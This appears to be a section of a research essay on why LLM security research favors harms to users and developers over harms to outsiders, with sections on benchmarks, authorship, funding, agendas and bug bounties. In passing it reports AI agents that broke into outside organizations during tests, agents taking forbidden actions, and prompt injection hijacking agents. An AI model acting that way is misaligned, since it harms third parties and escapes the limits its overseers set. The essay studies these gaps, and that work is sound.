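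Researchers have good reason to use a sandbox, where a failed test hurts nobody, but a sandbox contains only what its designers put there. They have to include the user's inbox and bank account, which the agent needs for its task, but they can leave out everyone else. If the agent misbehaves, the program can then record the user's loss of simulated money but not any harm to outsiders. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July affected outside organizations only because the isolation had failed.

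Fixed rules add another difficulty, because designers have to decide beforehand exactly what counts as harm. A program can easily check whether money went to the attacker's account, but harm to outsiders often depends on how they respond or what they wanted. The program can confirm that an agent sent an email, but not whether the recipient would have believed it or had asked not to receive any more. AgentHarm, whose tasks do target outsiders, uses written criteria to grade whether the agent carried out the harmful request, but it doesn't simulate what the victims then lose.

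Designers can work around some of this. StakeBench scores attacks on online sellers because their losses show up in the simulated shop. Li and colleagues also rate coverage of privacy risks as high, and some of the exposed data could belong to outsiders. But they rate coverage as low for what they call environment and ecosystem risks, which include physical injury, unauthorized transactions and tampered software that spreads to other agents.

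Good results on one kind of harm may not predict good results on another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, including AgentHarm and AgentDojo, and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Researchers who choose a benchmark for convenience therefore can't assume that a defense that protects users also protects outsiders.

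### Which came first

Benchmarks may also follow interest instead of creating it. AdvBench came from a paper mainly about a new jailbreak attack, so at least some researchers were working on jailbreaks before the benchmark existed. Researchers described prompt injection through websites and documents in 2023, a year before InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Yu and colleagues' 81% also fits this account, since people have to recognize a risk before they can build a test for it.

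The growth in datasets suggests the same thing. Röttger and colleagues found 9 datasets from 2020 or earlier, 16 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024. They note that the increases coincided with growing interest after the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. The number of agent safety benchmarks rose from 2 in 2023 to 40 by March 2026, while companies were bringing agents to market.

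Both explanations could be partly right. Someone interested in a new product may build a benchmark, and later researchers may then study only the harms that benchmark scores.

Researchers could test whether benchmarks attract research or only follow interest by counting papers on each harm month by month, before and after a benchmark's release, and comparing them with papers on a similar harm that had no benchmark at the time. If the benchmark attracts research, growth should speed up after its release relative to the other harm, and the additional papers should use it. If benchmarks only follow interest, growth should already be under way and continue at much the same pace. The comparison would have to account for product launches and the months it takes to write a paper. No published study appears to have done this for LLM security.

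StakeBench could help test whether available benchmarks explain the split, because it introduced a separate score for harm to online sellers in 2026. Papers about sellers could be compared with papers about other people affected by agents, such as those who receive emails from agents. If papers about sellers become much more numerous than the others over the next two years, and most of them use StakeBench, that would be much stronger evidence for the benchmark explanation than any of the counts so far. A surge in shopping agents over the same period would make the test inconclusive, unless the number of papers about sellers that don't use StakeBench grew much more slowly than the number that do.

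## Whether funding and industry authorship explain the split

The people who write and fund LLM security research may affect whose harms it studies. AI companies employ many of the researchers who study their models, and these companies have more to gain from research on model copying than from research on how much scam victims lose. Foundations and government agencies can favor a subject by funding it. Papers by company researchers should cover different harms from papers by university researchers if company authorship matters, and researchers should move toward the subjects that funders support if funding matters.

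### What companies and universities publish

The most useful comparison of company and university papers is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and behaviors, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics made up only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers.

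The percentages use fractional counting, which divides credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. This prevents a university project with one company author from being counted entirely as a company paper. It also lowers the totals, to 3,578 papers for the universities and 1,527 for the companies, because they exclude credit that goes to authors at other institutions. The table shows five of the eight topics, with shares calculated from those totals.

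| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

The top row comes closest to fraud, since phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Universities devoted almost three times as large a share of their papers to this topic as companies did, while companies devoted twice as large a share as universities to hallucinations and coding errors. These two rows fit the idea that companies prefer to study problems that make their products worse, because a model that makes things up annoys its developer's customers, while one that writes a convincing scam letter mainly harms other people. The bottom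 row fits less well. Companies have little reason to publicize evidence that their chatbots flatter people or keep them hooked, yet the two shares are about the same. That row includes only six company papers, though, so it is weak evidence.

The top row is a rough measure of research on fraud victims because it relies on the keywords "misinformation", "disinformation", "spam" and "phishing". The search would miss a paper that refers only to scams or impersonation, and it would count a paper on using a language model to protect people from spam. Such protective uses may be common among the results, because Strauss and colleagues classed only 38% of the papers matching these keywords as safety research.

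Even if the keywords classified every paper correctly, company authorship would explain only part of the low share. Companies and universities together published 61 papers on misinformation out of 5,105, or 1.2%. If companies had matched the universities' share, they would have published about 23 such papers instead of 8, and the overall share would have risen to only 1.5%.

### Why universities publish little on these topics too

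Companies may also influence what university researchers choose to study. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of how people use deployed models and what goes wrong, while outside researchers rely on press reports and a few public collections of chats. If a university researcher drops a study of scams because no company will share its logs, companies have influenced the literature in a way that a comparison of authors' employers would miss. Even with the logs, the researcher usually wouldn't know what the victims lost.

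Academics also have incentives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which supplied part of Strauss and colleagues' data, notes that research on how models work internally doesn't need the largest models and readily produces publishable papers, which suits academics. Much the same is true of jailbreak tests on open models, especially with the ready-made benchmarks described in the previous section.

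Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They say that this concern directs attention to what a model might do on its own, away from how companies sell it and people use it, and that this concern spread from companies to universities through research centers such as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They don't test this explanation, and the same institute later published the brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues on agents that serve companies at their users' expense. One brief doesn't refute the account, but it shows that such a center can also publish work on commercial harm.

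The research on copied models gives a stronger reason to doubt that authorship explains the split. Developers are the victims in that research, but university researchers wrote the survey, the benchmark and the critique of defenses discussed earlier. Company researchers have also studied dangers to outsiders. Anthropic staff, for example, helped measure how much harmful ability a copied model gains. An author's employer is therefore a poor guide to whose harm a particular paper studies.

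A study of joint work between companies and universities gives similar evidence. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. The content of the 1,919 papers with authors from both companies and academic institutions did not differ significantly from that of the others. But the comparison covered all of AI, and such an analysis can rate two jailbreak papers as almost identical even if one measures whether a model breaks its rules and the other measures whether volunteers fall for a scam.

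In their data, eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers are in mainland China, where companies, funders and access to data may all differ from those in the US. Strauss and colleagues sampled only US universities, so their results may not hold for the many LLM security papers written in mainland China.

### Industry money and citations

A company can also influence research by paying for it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies about 51%. The rest acknowledged no funding.

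| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public and non-profit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Papers with company funding were the most cited, so companies could have more influence on which topics researchers take up than their 10% suggests. Strauss and colleagues found a similar pattern for authorship, with company papers averaging 78 citations and university papers 22. But researchers also cite a paper because they use its software or model. The paper that introduced PyTorch, a programming library from Meta, has many citations, but they don't show whose harms the citing researchers study.

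Funding may not explain the extra citations, because companies may pay for work by researchers who are already well known or on subjects that are already popular. Gnewuch and Ruas found a weak correlation, of 0.133, between funding type and citations. They interpret this as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

They also report that company-funded research is "insular", meaning that it disproportionately cites other company-funded research. The effect is small, about two percentage points above the average for all funding types. The tendency to cite papers with the same type of funding was even stronger among publicly funded papers and unfunded papers. These results are poor evidence that company money has created a closed circle of researchers with its own view of which harms matter.

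These results aren't specific to security. None of the ten conferences is a security conference, and the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Acknowledgments also omit much of what companies provide, such as salaries for their own researchers or free use of their models. The study shows that company-funded papers are prominent in AI research, but not that company funding changes which victims researchers study.

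### Who funds safety research

Specialized funders have supported research on AI safety since before ChatGPT. A 2026 count used an LLM to identify 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. About 600 of the safety papers were linked, through an author's employer or the acknowledgments, to an organization or funder on a list of those active in AI safety.

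Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, dominates the philanthropic funding in that count. Authors credited it in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. But 120 is only about 5% of the safety papers. The links have also become less common as the field has grown. They covered 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 but only 150 of 954 from 2026, or about 16%. (The 2026 figure covers two of the three conferences and only papers whose full text was available.)

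Company authorship is limited too. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. By this count, the three companies together account for at most 10% of the papers. The count probably misses some links, but it would have to miss a great many for these organizations to have funded or written most of the research.

The other papers may still have had funding. The published results give totals for three philanthropic funders but for no government agency. They leave out the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the European Union's research programs, which both support a great deal of ordinary university research. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the EU's Horizon 2020 program was the most common funder in their data, followed by British and German public research funders. A safety paper that one of these bodies funded could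 easily appear unconnected to a safety funder.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on a log of 323 events up to June 2026, suggests that the missing agencies matter, because it estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The largest government sources it identifies are listed below.

| Government source | Recorded money for AI safety |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million |
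| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 million |
| Canada | $36.5 million |
| NSF | $20 million |
| Australia | $19.7 million |

These five add up to about $309 million, or 40% of the roughly $764 million in individual grants that the history records. Some of the money pays for government institutes' own work, so it won't all appear in the acknowledgments of university papers. The totals also don't show how much went to security, let alone to research on a particular victim.

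The same history gives a reason to doubt that topics simply follow grants. Published research on models' inner workings was about 37 times what the roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict, while AI governance had fewer publications than its funding would predict. AI companies' spending on their own research could explain some of the difference, because the log records grants and not salaries. A few million dollars for research on fraud victims might therefore produce many papers or very few, depending on whether researchers already want to do the work.

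### What research agendas ask for

Funders also influence research by saying what they think is needed. In 2025, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks brought together experts on agents. The resulting roadmap, *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), is unusual because its three main parts are organized largely by what needs protection.

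| Part of the roadmap | Length | Goals | Suggested actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting agents from outside attack | About 8 pages | 3 | 15 |
| Protecting what users entrust to agents | About 11 pages | 5 | 14 |
| Protecting third parties from malicious agents | About 4 pages | 2 | 9 |

Of the 38 suggested actions, 9 (24%) are for third parties. The other 29 mainly help the people and organizations that run agents. They include ways to check an agent's identity, restore the agent after an attack, limit how it can use a credit card, and keep a record of its actions that it can't alter.

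The count is approximate because protecting one group can also help another. For example, one goal in the part on users is to contain an agent that misbehaves, which could also protect outsiders like the organizations that Claude models broke into during tests. The roadmap doesn't rank its suggestions, so a shorter part isn't necessarily a lower priority.

A bigger limitation is that the roadmap's actions for protecting third parties focus on systems. Its table of contents refers to "securing third parties from malicious agents", but its summary describes the same part as securing "systems". The nine actions match the summary and include finding flaws in software, watching networks for suspicious agents, and setting up decoy systems to attract them. These would help a hospital whose computers an agent attacks, but would do much less for a patient who gets a call from a cloned voice, since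 a scammer can defraud the patient without breaking into a system. Fraud and impersonation were among the questions for the workshop, but none of the nine actions deals directly with people who lose money to a scam.

The roadmap does take conflicts between users and companies more seriously than most prompt injection research does. Nichols and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to compare health insurance plans that always steers people toward the same one. They treat this as a failure to protect the user's goal, even if the user would have chosen that plan anyway. They also ask which important security tasks companies are unlikely to turn into products. Helping victims who aren't anyone's customers could be one, but the roadmap doesn't answer the question.

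A newer agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives more attention to developers. More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society helped choose and rank its research and policy goals. Their top-rated goal was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Two others in the top ten involve hardware that protects a model's weights, so at least three of the ten deal with theft from developers.

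The rankings do include harm to others. The top ten includes research on writing safer code with AI, partly to limit risks to society. A separate list of the most cost-effective goals includes studying how AI abilities could affect society. Neither list has a goal specifically about fraud victims, people in sexual images or people whose data a model holds.

Some of this reflects who took part and how Gekker and colleagues define the field. They define AI security as the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, so helping someone recover from a romance scam would probably fall outside it. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems, and they disclose that some of their recommendations could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers check whether such interests had affected the results. The agenda also shares two authors with the 2025 roadmap, so the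 two documents aren't independent evidence of what funders want.

### Government programs

Government programs also focus on systems. The 2025 roadmap mentions TrojAI, a US intelligence program that has spent millions of dollars on detecting models that someone has secretly tampered with. This mostly protects whoever deploys such a model. The roadmap also cites AIxCC, a US government competition in which AI systems find and repair flaws in software. Fixing these flaws protects the software's owners and the people whose records it holds.

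*Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, recommends that governments pay for important work that others leave underfunded. It counts a subject as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. For important subjects that fail this test, such as supply chain security (protecting the outside components that go into an AI system) and stronger controls on access to models, it suggests larger and longer government grants. Work on these two subjects mainly protects developers and deployers, although a tampered component can harm everyone who relies on the finished product.

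The test could disadvantage research on third parties. A project that follows fraud victims for several years, with help from banks and the police, might show little improvement after two years. The survey's argument for longer grants would apply to that project as much as to supply chains, if experts considered it important enough.

Researchers also help decide what governments ask for. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) examined calls for AI research from the US Department of Defense and concluded that the department and the research community drew each other into a shared agenda. If that is typical, the wording of a call is weak evidence that a government imposed a subject on researchers, because some applicants may have suggested it.

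### What OpenAI pays outsiders to find

Companies also pay outsiders for specific findings through bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. A bounty's rules show which losses the company is willing to pay to prevent. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, launched in March 2026, covers safety problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. OpenAI had earlier told Iqbal and colleagues that the plugin problems they found posed no security risk to its platform. Under the newer program, the lack of a security risk alone would not disqualify a report.

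OpenAI, SecurityWeek and ITPro (in *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*) describe the program in enough detail for a rough classification by victim.

| Problem covered by the program | Who would be harmed |
|---|---|
| An attacker's text hijacks someone's agent or extracts their data | User |
| An OpenAI agent takes forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale | Developer |
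| A flaw exposes OpenAI's confidential information | Developer |
| A weakness affects the integrity of accounts or the platform | Developer, possibly users |
| An OpenAI agent takes some other harmful action | Anyone, including third parties |

Other flaws that could lead directly to user harm may also earn a reward, but OpenAI decides case by case and expects a specific fix. The rules have no separate category for harm to third parties. A report could qualify if an agent harms a third party directly, but it would be much harder to fit a case where a pensioner loses savings to a scam letter written by a chatbot.

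The conditions favor flaws that are easy to demonstrate. ITPro reports that the behavior must occur in at least 50% of attempts, and that researchers may attack only their own test accounts. These rules make sense for a company that must check many reports without putting customers at risk, but they could exclude rare failures with serious consequences. For example, the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened far too rarely to meet the 50% rule, although someone who found the cause might be able to trigger the same failure more reliably.

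One company's bounty can't explain the split across thousands of papers, many of which came out before it existed. It could still affect later work, because a researcher who can earn a bounty for hijacking an agent has one more reason to study prompt injection. Comparing papers on the problems it covers with papers on similar problems it doesn't cover would help show whether it does.

### Selection or influence?

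If company researchers do publish less about harm to outsiders, their employer might have steered them away from the subject (influence), or it might have hired people who were never interested in it (selection). The same two explanations apply to funding. A foundation that supports work on model theft may have persuaded researchers to take it up, or may have paid people who would have done it anyway.

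If funders and employers influence what people study, a new grant program could fairly quickly increase research on a neglected type of victim. If they mostly select people who already study a subject, the program would run short of applicants unless universities also trained more researchers in that area.

Researchers often move between universities and companies, so selection is plausible. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study in which 25% of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry. These moves also let researchers study the problem by following the same people before and after they change jobs.

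Suppose researchers who later join AI companies devote 4% of their papers to harm to outsiders before they move and 2% afterwards, while researchers of similar seniority who stay at universities devote 6% throughout. The gap between the groups is two percentage points before the move, which suggests selection, and it grows to four afterwards, which is consistent with influence. To make this comparison for LLM security, someone would have to read the papers and record the named victim and measured loss in each, because a keyword search would miss too much.

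Even then, a drop after the move could have other causes. Some people may take a company job because they already want to change subjects. Others may keep studying the same harm but publish less about it. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe much of their work on scams in misuse reports rather than in research papers. Interviews with people who have left these companies could help distinguish a change of interest from a decision not to publish.

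Researchers could test whether grants influence what people study by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with applicants who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be similar, so any later difference in their research topics would probably be due to the funding. The comparison would require funders to share rejected applications and their scores, which they usually keep private.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX offers another possible test. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the FTX Future Fund gave $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August 2022, before the exchange failed in November. Some recipients had to pay back what they had received. The funding stopped for reasons unrelated to what the recipients studied, so researchers could compare their later papers with those of people whose funding continued. ChatGPT also came out that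 November, but it would have affected both groups. The main difficulty is that few of the recipients are likely to have worked on LLM security.

A funder could get a clearer answer by running a new grant program as an experiment. It could invite proposals on what AI-assisted fraud does to victims, remove the weak ones, and choose among the rest by lottery. If the applicants who lose the lottery study fraud victims anyway, the program has mostly funded people already committed to the subject. If they go back to testing whether chatbots break their developers' rules, the grants have changed what the winners study.
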